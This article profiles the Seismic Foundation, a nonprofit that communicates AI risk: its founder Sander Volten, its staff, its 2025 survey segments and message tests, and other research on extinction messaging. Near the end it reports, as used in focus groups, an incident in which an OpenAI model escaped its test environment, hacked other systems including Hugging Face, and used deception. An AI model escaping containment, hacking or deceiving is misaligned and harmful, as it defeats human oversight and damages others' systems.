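# The Seismic Foundation: its founding, people and history

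## What is the Seismic Foundation, and what is it trying to do?

The Seismic Foundation is a small nonprofit that uses marketing, media and opinion research to make the risks of artificial intelligence matter to non-specialists. Sander Volten, a former advertising executive, founded and leads it. Several unrelated businesses share the name, including a sales-software company and some blockchain firms.

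### AI risk and the turn to the public

AI risk includes lost jobs, the harm a chatbot can do to a lonely teenager, and catastrophe. Existential risk, the most extreme kind, is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of opinion at Harvard. But in April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of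 imminent danger to humanity.

The AI safety movement is made up of researchers, campaigners and donors who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. For about a decade, its members mostly talked to elites. Rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade influential institutions that existential risk was serious. According to the Inquirer, the money created a pipeline of people into jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. There are enough of these donors that Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat them as a separate branch of philanthropy.

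Some groups have since turned to the general public, mostly through people who already have an audience. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. A fellowship in Berkeley took on experienced content creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of their output in that time deal with AI's effects on society. The approach appeals to these groups because an established creator can reach far more people than a group's own channel. All the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

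The Inquirer describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Several other campaigns in the newspaper's account lead with rogue machines and the end of humanity. Seismic told the paper that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damaged relationships, so it prefers to lead with a different aspect of the issue.

### The mission, in Seismic's own words

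The Seismic Foundation's most firmly dated mission statement is in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a press release dated 17 July that announced a survey of public opinion. In it, the organisation says its purpose is to make responsible AI "a human priority" and ensure that the integration of AI into society is "beneficial for everyone". It intends to use media and data to raise awareness, build understanding, create urgency and encourage action among "key decision-makers and their constituents". Constituents can vote decision-makers out, so Seismic wants a public that politicians have to answer to, as well as one that knows about AI.

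Nearly the same text appears in Volten's speaker biography for a 2025 meeting, Women's Forum's *Sander Volten*, which has "beneficial for everyone" and the same list of aims, though it mentions only media, not data. Nearly the same text is also in the organisation's entry on a job board for charities, Idealist's *Seismic Foundation*, which was online in August 2026.

Populer's *Seismic Foundation*, an undated company profile that was online in May 2026, gives a different version. It calls for the integration of AI to be "safe and beneficial for everyone", and it refers to education on "mitigating the risks associated with AI" where the press release refers to building an understanding of AI. It still mentions the urgency, the decision-makers and the constituents.

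The dates don't show whether Seismic dropped the language of safety to reach a wider audience or took it up later. Both wordings were online in 2026, and Populer's text could be older or newer than the press release, since a profile can go a year without an update. An organisation may also describe itself differently to different readers without changing what it does.

Its staff's writing for specialists is much plainer than any of these statements. In November 2025 two members of staff and two outside partners published *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk. It lists catastrophic damage, loss of control and human extinction among the dangers that policy has to reduce. The paper accepts extinction as a reason for acting but objects to it as an opening message.

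### A marketing centre, and whom it serves

On Idealist, Seismic calls itself a "center of marketing excellence" that provides specialist marketing and communications capabilities. The phrase comes from business, where a centre of excellence is usually a group of specialists that the rest of a company can draw on, so it suggests that Seismic lends its skills to other organisations. But Seismic doesn't name any clients in the listing or explain whether it charges, or whether it advises other charities, runs its own campaigns or does both.

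Its public work points to both. Seismic addressed the 2025 press release to the general news media under its own name. *From catastrophic to concrete*, its paper with the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, ends with tasks for "communicators and policymakers", and the Centre offers the full text as a free download. Philip Trippenbach, who co-wrote the paper, is Seismic's strategy director and a former CBC and BBC journalist. He put the case to the movement itself in a March 2026 podcast interview, For Humanity's *How to Talk About AI Risk Without Scaring People Away*. According to the programme notes, Seismic exists to raise the salience of AI risk through "targeted, professional communications".

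Other organisations can therefore get at least three things from Seismic without hiring it: surveys that sort the public into audience segments, groups with similar attitudes that a campaign can address together; tests that compare ways of framing a message; and its staff's public arguments for a strategy based on the results. The listing, the paper and the programme notes do not identify any nonprofit for which Seismic plans or produces campaigns.

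### Awareness and salience

Seismic writes on Idealist, "Awareness is one thing, raising cultural salience is another." Awareness means people have heard of an issue, while salience is how much weight they give it when they judge, vote or act. Trippenbach and colleagues use a version of salience that pollsters can measure, which is where the public ranks an issue among important problems.

Suppose a nurse with two school-age children has read about the 2023 statement on extinction and tells a pollster she agrees with it. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence. The pollster then asks which problems matter most to her. She names her rent, staffing at her hospital, her son's mental health and a war abroad, and AI comes ninth. At the next election, one candidate promises safety tests for AI and the other promises cheaper housing, and she votes for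 the second. She is fully aware of AI risk, but it has almost no salience for her, so her agreement does not help the candidate who took up the issue.

Seismic's own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found much the same pattern. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, while in various polls around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

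A campaign can change the nurse's vote in two ways. It can try to raise AI on her list as a subject of its own, from ninth place to second, or it can connect AI to something already near the top, for instance by telling her what chatbots have done to some teenagers' mental health. Seismic takes the second route, which doesn't require her to care about AI as a separate subject, only to see its role in problems she already cares about. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security, once separate causes, merged into "the environment", though they call the analogy a heuristic and not a prediction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* draws a similar lesson from climate campaigning, where linking the long-term danger to an immediate harm such as traffic pollution made a global problem more tangible.

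The ranking dates from mid-2025, and opinion may have moved since. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported in September that half of the voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast. In October, International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported that 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. These numbers are large, but they measure concern, and the nurse could hold both views and still vote on housing. *UK Compass*, a British report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, offers better evidence of salience. It found that views on AI were increasingly shaping how people vote.

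### From research to policy

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its work is supposed to lead to the result it wants. Seismic's can be written as a chain:

research → message → public concern → political pressure → policy

Seismic does the research and develops the messages, and it documents both in its published work. It also tries to influence public concern directly through its media work. It hopes to encourage political pressure, but that pressure has to come from voters, campaign groups and journalists, and legislators and regulators decide policy.

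Trippenbach and colleagues use historical examples to support the middle of the chain. They cite civil rights, climate and gun rights as causes in which campaigns put an issue on the political agenda, and they credit films with helping: *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, *An Inconvenient Truth* on climate and *Blackfish* on captive whales. They also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. That figure shows that groups can succeed, but not how often they do, because it leaves out those that tried and failed.

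Public concern about AI doesn't seem to lead to much political pressure at the moment. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a research proposal on the charity funding site Manifund, describes a "mobilization gap" in which people worry but few join a group, march or write to a representative. Seismic has to show that its preferred subjects can move people to act, and jobs are a difficult case. Messages about jobs scored best in its tests, but people in its focus groups rarely connected a threat to their own work with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

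Even if the pressure comes, it still has to produce the right kind of policy. Trippenbach and colleagues rely here on what they call "policy demand", in which complaints from many constituencies give politicians a reason to act more broadly than any single complaint requires. Their example is the suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. A legislature responding to those deaths might require safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal liability for developers. These measures would also help against a far more dangerous system. But the legislature might equally settle for age limits and content warnings, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such gestures could calm the public without putting useful safeguards in place. A campaign could also provoke the industry into organising against it.

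The most serious doubt is whether public opinion affects policy. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that economic elites dominate policy in the United States, which would leave ordinary voters with little independent effect. Peter Sparber, who helped the tobacco industry fight off regulation, argued on For Humanity in January 2026 that public outrage rarely becomes effective policy, because a rich industry can delay enforcement and win over its regulators. He would rather use liability and investor pressure to make unsafe AI bad for business. The programme notes for Trippenbach's interview two months later put technology lobbying at $400,000 a day.

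Paul Burstein's review of research on whether governments respond to public opinion found that opinion does affect policy, and affects it more as an issue becomes more salient. This is compatible with the finding that elites dominate policy, because most policy questions never reach most voters. An average over all of them could show elites winning nearly everywhere and still hide real public influence on the few that people follow closely. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that elites and institutions mainly determine the outcome on issues of low salience, and they expect AI policy to favour the industry unless the public mobilises on a large scale.

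So if the doubt is right about quiet issues, it supports Seismic's work as much as it counts against it. But a loud issue does not necessarily win. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* agrees with Seismic that campaigners should start from what people already care about. It cites local moratoriums on data centres as proof that public pressure on AI is real, but argues that this pressure is disjointed and has so far failed to bring in safeguards for the most advanced models.

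## Who founded it, when and where, and who works there?

Sander Volten founded the Seismic Foundation, most likely in 2025 and within months of leaving a long career in advertising. Its press release of July 2025 and Volten's Women's Forum biography from the same year both call him its founder, and no source names a co-founder. Both texts came from Seismic or from Volten himself, so someone else could have helped start it without being called a founder.

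### Volten's career in advertising

Volten studied at the University of Amsterdam and at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He became chief executive of the Dutch branch of Euro RSCG, an international advertising network, and managing director of its European digital business. These details come from his profile, *Sander Volten*, on the website of Aflatoun International, a charity whose supervisory board he joined in 2019.

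He then founded Kingsday, an Amsterdam agency that specialised in data and digital work, with several partners. *180 Amsterdam*, a staff page in the advertising directory AdForum, describes Kingsday as flourishing after five years, with campaigns for Heineken's Amstel and Affligem beers, Rabobank and PepsiCo. Kingsday merged with 180 Amsterdam, and Volten ran the combined agency. *180 Kingsday, 6 Months On*, on the trade news site LBB, presents the merger as a match between 180's international creative work and Kingsday's skill with digital and social media.

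By January 2021 he was global chief executive of 180, working from Amsterdam. That month the agency opened an office in New York and a Middle Eastern hub in Dubai and Doha, according to LBB's *180 Expands Global Footprint with Launch of New York and Middle East* (2021). Volten's 2025 biography puts the workforce at more than 300 people in Amsterdam, Los Angeles, New York and Dubai. The 2024 announcement of his departure doesn't list Dubai among the offices and describes the Middle Eastern business as a partnership with TBWA, which, like 180, is owned by the American advertising group Omnicom.

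Under Volten, 180 expanded beyond the television advertising it was known for and set up separate units for brand consultancy, social media and luxury goods. Its clients included DHL, BMW, Dior and PepsiCo. This work gave Volten experience in getting large numbers of people to notice and remember something, which Seismic says the subject of AI lacks. None of it was in AI policy or research.

His work outside the agencies is closer to what Seismic does. He sat on the board of SIRE, a Dutch organisation where advertising people create public awareness campaigns for social causes, including some of the country's best known. He was also on the board of VEA, the Dutch association of communications agencies. With the Refugee Talent Hub and the National Postcode Lottery, he started an initiative to bring refugees into Amsterdam's creative industry.

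In 2019 Volten joined Aflatoun International, a charity that promotes social and financial education for children. His field on its supervisory board was brand, marketing and communications. He told the charity he liked that it was small and entrepreneurial and worked through partners, which would also be a fair description of Seismic. The profile dates from his years at 180 Kingsday, so it doesn't show whether he is still on the board. His 2025 biography mentions the board role without dates, and an unspecified role in the 5 May festival, which celebrates the liberation of the Netherlands in 1945.

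### Why he left, and why AI

The agency 180 announced on 25 September 2024 that Volten would step down at the end of the year. LBB's *180 Global CEO Sander Volten Announces Departure After 8 Successful Years* (2024) and, in the Dutch trade press, Fonk Magazine's *Sander Volten vertrekt eind 2024 bij 180 Global* (2024) both give his reason as a wish to pursue opportunities outside advertising. The articles are nearly identical, though Fonk's adds a Dutch translation, so they amount to one statement by the agency rather than two independent reports. Eight years in charge by the end of 2024 would put his start in about 2016 or 2017.

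Neither article mentions AI. Volten said he wanted to find "my own World As It Could Be", a play on 180's slogan about seeing the world as it could be. The Dutch version lacks the play on words, and he is just looking for something new to make his own. He may already have had Seismic in mind and kept quiet about it, as departing executives often do, or he may have turned to AI only after he left.

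He has not publicly explained, even in his later statements, why he chose AI over other causes that could use a marketing executive. The 2025 biography moves from Seismic's mission to his time at 180 with no account of how one led to the other, and in the press release he talks about the survey results, not himself.

### When Seismic began

The company profile on Populer gives 2025 as the founding year but doesn't define "founded". The definition can matter for a young charity, because people may work on an idea for months before they register a legal body. In the United States, that body must exist before it can apply for federal tax exemption, which, if granted, often applies retroactively from the date of incorporation. The public launch can fall anywhere between these steps.

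The best evidence for when Seismic began work is the June 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on. Somebody first had to write the questionnaire, have it translated for France, Germany and Poland, and arrange representative samples in five countries, so work must have begun some time before June. No known Seismic activity dates from 2024, when Volten was still running 180. He could have planned Seismic in autumn 2024, but a start in the first half of 2025 fits everything on record.

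Seismic's first firmly dated public appearance is the press release of 17 July 2025. The release mentions Seismic in passing as an existing nonprofit rather than announcing its launch, so Seismic may have gone public more quietly earlier that year.

Seismic's date of incorporation and exact legal form are unknown. Populer, the press release and Seismic's listing on Idealist all describe it as a nonprofit, but none gives a registration number or mentions tax exemption. An American nonprofit gets its legal existence from a state and its tax exemption from the federal government, and it can exist without the exemption. Some new groups start with neither a legal entity nor an exemption of their own and operate under an established charity's exemption, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship.

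The word "foundation" doesn't establish Seismic's legal form or where it is registered either. An American charity can use the word whether or not it gives out grants. In the Netherlands a foundation, or *stichting*, is a specific legal form that a notary has to set up, but only the founder's career suggests that Seismic might have a Dutch legal body. Delaware's company register would show whether and when Seismic incorporated there, the American tax authority's public database would show any tax exemption of its own, and the Dutch trade register would show any Dutch counterpart.

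### Three American addresses

Seismic's public traces point to three places in the United States, and none of them comes with a street address.

Populer lists Seismic's headquarters as Wilmington, Delaware. Many companies are formally based in Wilmington but do business elsewhere, because Delaware has company law that businesses like and doesn't require them to operate in the state. They only need a registered agent, a person or firm with a Delaware address who accepts legal papers on their behalf. The listing therefore suggests that Seismic incorporated in Delaware, but it is weak evidence that anyone works there.

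The July 2025 press release has a New York dateline, but that doesn't show that Seismic has an office there. The organisation that issues a release chooses the dateline, which is the place name at the top, and New York is an obvious choice for reaching American media. Volten also has a connection with the city, since AdForum lists him in both Amsterdam and New York during his time at 180, and he may well have been there in July.

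The third place is Washington, DC. In August 2026, Idealist listed it as the location of both the organisation and its one vacancy, which was remote. An employer might list a remote job in Washington because it wants someone near Congress and the federal agencies, even if none of the other staff live nearby.

Seismic may well have no office. It has few known staff, at least some of its work is remote, and two of its leading figures made their careers in Amsterdam and Britain. The title of the vacancy, "Program Lead, North America", also makes more sense if Seismic works on other continents too.

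### The staff

Only Volten, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala appear by name as members of Seismic. Trippenbach and Scala signed the November 2025 paper on Seismic's behalf, and the paper gives their affiliation but no job titles.

The career of Trippenbach, Seismic's strategy director, is much better documented. In *#4PRQs for*, an interview on a blog for public relations graduates, Philip Trippenbach of the communications firm Edelman describes how he got into the business. The interview long predates Seismic, but he is almost certainly the same man, because the name matches and so do the two broadcasters on his CV, the CBC in Canada and the BBC in Britain. He studied international development, took a master's degree in journalism at Carleton University in Ottawa and worked for the CBC as a radio and television producer and reporter. He then moved to Britain and joined the BBC's current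 affairs department, where he turned to digital projects.

He says the most successful of those was *Britain's Real Class System*, which he calls the country's biggest ever study of social class. His current employer also sorts the public into groups, based on their attitudes to AI.

After the BBC he was editor-in-chief of a small start-up. He joined Edelman in 2012 as an account director and became its UK head of influence in September 2016, according to Blogosphere's *Series 1, Ep 2*, the notes to a podcast about influencer marketing. His job was to find people with an online following who could share a client's message. One campaign he worked on paired the payments company PayPal with a pole-to-pole expedition.

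Trippenbach told the blog that Edelman was "in the business of getting ideas into people's heads". He said companies once had to go through journalists to reach a large audience, but could now also publish on their own channels or work with influencers. An influencer with a million followers is little use to a client if they write about cats, because the messenger needs the right audience and some authority on the subject. AI safety groups that pay popular creators face the same problem, and he had been working on it for years before they did.

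The record doesn't show when he moved from Edelman to Seismic. He has since become the organisation's main voice within the AI safety movement. London Futurists, a discussion group, built an online event around his video conversation with John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, which campaigns on extinction risk. The guests announced for the event, a debate on how to talk about AI risk, included people from PauseAI and ControlAI. The event page doesn't list any of them as Seismic staff or advisers.

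Scala's job title, earlier career and date of arrival are all unclear. The paper establishes only that she was at Seismic in November 2025.

The Philadelphia Inquirer called Seismic "a group of marketing veterans", which is a reasonable summary of its leadership but may not describe everyone who works there. The phrase fits Volten, who has more than two decades of experience in marketing, according to his AdForum biography. It fits Trippenbach less well. He had spent years at a large communications firm, but he told the blog that he was not an "agency guy" and that he came from journalism. For Scala, there is nothing to check the description against.

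Populer puts Seismic's staff in the size band of 2 to 10 employees, which is consistent with the three known names. An organisation that small can still survey 10,000 people, because polling companies usually recruit the respondents and collect the answers. Seismic was hoping to grow by hiring a North American program lead in August 2026, when Idealist listed the vacancy. It is not known whether anyone got the job.

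### Board, advisers and money

No source names any of Seismic's board members or advisers. If Seismic is an incorporated nonprofit in the United States, it must have a governing board. Volten's board seats at SIRE, VEA and Aflatoun do not link those organisations to Seismic.

The November 2025 paper has two authors from outside the foundation, Jai Bhambra of Blue State and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations. The three organisations were therefore partners on one publication, but this is not evidence that any of them funds, advises or governs another.

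No source names a funder, although somebody has paid for a five-country survey, a message test with 1,063 people and at least a few salaries. The money could have come from Volten himself, a donor, or fees for the marketing services Seismic advertises. The Inquirer names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, but it mentions them in connection with their early investment in the AI company Anthropic and doesn't say that either of them funds Seismic.

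A tax return might narrow this down. Most tax-exempt charities in the United States must file a public annual return listing their income, spending and board members, although very small ones file only a brief notice. If Seismic had its own exemption and kept its accounts by calendar year, its 2025 return would have been due in May 2026, or in November with an extension. But even a full return might show only how much money Seismic had and not who gave it, because a charity that raises its money from the public can leave donors' names out of the published version.

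### Seismic's development by date

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 180 announces that Volten will leave at the end of the year | LBB; Fonk Magazine |
| 2025 | Founding year on a company profile, with no day or month | Populer |
| June 2025 | Fieldwork for the survey in five countries | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| 17 July 2025 | First firmly dated public statement, with a New York dateline | Seismic Foundation |
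| 10 November 2025 | Paper with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Press description as "marketing veterans" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| August 2026 | Vacancy for a remote North American program lead online | Idealist |

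## What has it published, and does other evidence support its approach?

Seismic's known research publications are a July 2025 survey report and a November 2025 paper on messages about AI risk, written with two partners. Experiments by other groups support its view that extinction is a weak opening message for the general public, but their findings differ from Seismic's, and from one another, on what works better.

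### The July 2025 survey

*On the Razor's Edge: AI vs. Everything We Care About* reports the June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues describe each national sample as representative, and weighted the answers to match each country's population. They refer readers to the full report for details. Neither their paper nor the Seismic Foundation's press release names the company that collected the answers or the characteristics used for weighting.

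According to the press release, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by 3 to 1. About a third said AI made them hopeful about the future, a third were fearful and the rest were in between. Among parents, 67% would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. The November paper gives 69% for the same finding and doesn't explain the difference.

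Some of these results are more certain than others. Random samples vary by chance, and for an evenly split question the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of respondents, or about 1 percentage point for 10,000 people and 2 points for 2,000. When Seismic asked whether a partner's deep emotional or romantic relationship with an AI would be the same as infidelity, 50% of Americans said yes, compared with 37% of the French. The margin of error for the difference between two samples of 2,000 is about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 13-point gap.

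The order of the top two worries is less certain. The 60% and the 57% are answers to different questions, and a small change of wording could reverse them. A 3-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance in a perfect random sample of 10,000, but opinion surveys rarely have one. The paper describes the 57% as concern about AI's effect on "jobs and employment", a much milder worry than mass unemployment.

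Volten drew a bolder conclusion in the press release, comparing public opinion to a forest with five "tinder-dry" places where one scandal or round of layoffs could start a blaze. A single survey can't show that opinion is about to change, because it has no earlier reading to compare with. American opinion of AI did worsen afterwards. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 30% to 20% in a year. Neither pollster tracked Seismic's five groups, so it's unclear whether those groups led the shift.

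### The five segments

Seismic identified five audience segments: the Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. It found them by showing respondents fifteen pairs of opposed statements and asking them to place themselves on a scale between the statements in each pair.

The analysts rescaled all fifteen scales to make them comparable, then used principal component analysis, which reduces the number of dimensions by combining questions whose answers tend to move together. Without this step, a survey with five similar questions about civic life would count that subject five times. Next they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the respondents as several overlapping groups and estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group. They assigned each person to their most probable group.

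Adding more clouds always fits the data better, so the analysts used the Bayesian information criterion to decide when to stop. The criterion is −2 log L + k log n, where L measures how well the model fits, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better, and each extra parameter adds a penalty of log n. This gave them twenty segments.

Seismic then picked five of the twenty groups because their members were more worried about AI, or saw their jobs as more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to take civic action. It set the other fifteen aside, so the results don't show that the public as a whole falls into five groups ready to act. The analysis also gave each country equal weight, although the United States has about nine times as many people as Poland.

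Trippenbach and colleagues put most hope in two of the five audiences. The Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, keen users of AI who join protests more often than average and fear for their own white-collar jobs. The World Guardians, who appear to be the Globalist Guardians under another name, number about 31.2 million. They are older, richer and socially progressive, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about the wider world than about their own jobs. Only 49% of them worry about AI replacing human relationships. If this was the same question that produced the 60% figure for the whole sample, Seismic's headline finding would be a poor way to approach this group.

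### Three barriers to talking about extinction

The November 2025 paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail with most people. First, people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to what they already believe, so they are likely to dismiss a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Second, people underestimate exponential growth, which makes a story about AI improving itself ever faster feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage best with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

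Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, with moving the public, which looks like a counterexample to their argument. They reply that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explains why nuclear war didn't feel abstract, but not why the fear of death failed to put viewers off, so the first barrier may be weaker than the paper suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

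The paper instead proposes starting with harms that people can easily picture. It cites Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot became news in August 2025. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and any parent can imagine losing a child. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped that month. Searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and an international summit on AI safety, rose at the same time. The paper treats search data as a limited guide because they swing with the news and don't show whether anyone will stay involved.

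### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran a message test on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited participants online through five panel companies, which they don't name, and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The test had 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. It prevents people from calling everything important, as they often do when they rate messages one by one.

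Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least, so the theme seems to work however a campaigner words it. Existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's abstract says it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

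The test has three important weaknesses. Respondents judged which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, but the test did not give them a petition to sign. The scores are also relative, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people if they saw it alone. Finally, each theme had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its average. One line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, and a badly chosen line could do the same to existential risk.

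### Did concern about loss of control halve?

The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes to Seismic the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners talked about extinction more than ever. If true, this would be strong evidence against the campaigners' approach.

But Trippenbach and colleagues at Seismic write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%, citing a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's 2025 survey. Seismic's only known survey of the public on this subject took place in June 2025, so the 67% must come from an earlier survey by someone else. The two figures would be comparable only if both surveys asked similar people in the same countries the same question and counted the same answers as concern. The essay, the press release and the paper don't show that they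 did.

A drop like the one from 67% to 36% can come from counting different answers, even if opinion hasn't changed. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a poll of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 85% were at least somewhat concerned about losing human oversight, 58% were very or extremely concerned, and 31% were extremely concerned. Without a comparison of the original questions, the drop is not good evidence of a trend.

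### What moves people to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, has come closer to measuring action. It proposed on Manifund to test messages about several AI harms on about 1,600 people and record what they did as well as what they intended to do. It ran a larger trial in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about different harms, assigned at random, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results later. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

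| AI harm | American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab's British trial, score for mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | No messages | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest of six themes | 58 |
| Relationships | No separate theme | 38 |
| Children | High, and steady across messages | No score for children with AI companions |
| Extinction | Lowest of six themes | 14 |

Because the top harm scores exactly 100, the index probably measures the other harms against it. The scores are not percentages of people, so extinction may still have moved some participants.

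Both tests ranked extinction last, using different methods in different countries, and that is the best support Seismic has. The trial supports its other advice less well. Relationships were the top worry in Seismic's survey but scored only 38 for mobilisation in the trial, and jobs scored little more than half as high as the environment. Seismic's message test left out environmental harms, so it couldn't have shown how strong they were. What people worry about most is evidently a poor guide to what they will act on. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, and people may feel sad or uneasy about a lonely man with a chatbot girlfriend without being angry at anyone.

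The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter on resistance to AI, draws a different lesson from Social Change Lab's research. It reports that AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern and is therefore the harm most likely to set off protest. Warfare may cause the most concern, but the trial's results on relationships call into question whether that makes it the most likely to set off protest.

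Events outside the laboratory fit the high score for the environment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI's largest protest with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. The petition gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison isn't quite fair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the townspeople had a particular building to stop and a local council that could stop it. Still, a campaigner who wants action would do well to look for problems where people can easily take part, the target is specific, and a local body has the power to act.

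### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction messages often have a different objection from Seismic's. They argue that speculative dangers draw attention away from bias, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

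The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

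So a charity that warns of extinction probably isn't making its readers care less about biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the experiments can't show whether politicians, journalists and donors neglect present harms. Unlike a newspaper reader's capacity for worry, a funder's budget is fixed, so money given to one cause can't go to another.

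### The case for extinction messages

ControlAI has centred its work with legislators on catastrophic risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which otherwise agrees with Seismic, credits a three-person ControlAI team with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. Their support may help a bill more than the concern of a hundred thousand voters would.

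There is also evidence that ordinary people respond to catastrophic risk when it is presented in the right way. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a survey experiment in which 1,200 Americans, split into three groups, read different articles about AI catastrophe. Both fear and hope were associated with greater stated willingness to act. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern because they were vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. This weakens Seismic's objection that catastrophic dangers are too abstract, since a writer can make them concrete by describing a victim.

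Loss of control also matters to some people who already want action. JUST Capital asked Americans who supported a pause in AI development what they would most want addressed. Data privacy and security came first with 21%, followed by a category covering AI safety, loss of control and AI causing harm with 20%. That category is broad enough to include people worried about a faulty medical chatbot.

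Seismic replies that this evidence concerns the wrong audience. A legislator can listen to an hour's briefing, ask questions and take credit for a sensible bill, while a voter gives an advert a few seconds. Trippenbach and colleagues add that members of the AI safety movement are unusual because warnings of extinction moved them to act, and that they may wrongly expect others to react the same way. This is a good response to ControlAI's success in Parliament, but a weaker one to the two experiments on articles and stories, whose participants were not legislators. However, neither experiment compared warnings about catastrophe with messages about jobs or children.

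Newer tests suggest that campaigners can discuss both present problems and catastrophic risks if they put them in the right order. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to a script on AI risk. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

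In the first round, the case for catastrophic risk relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

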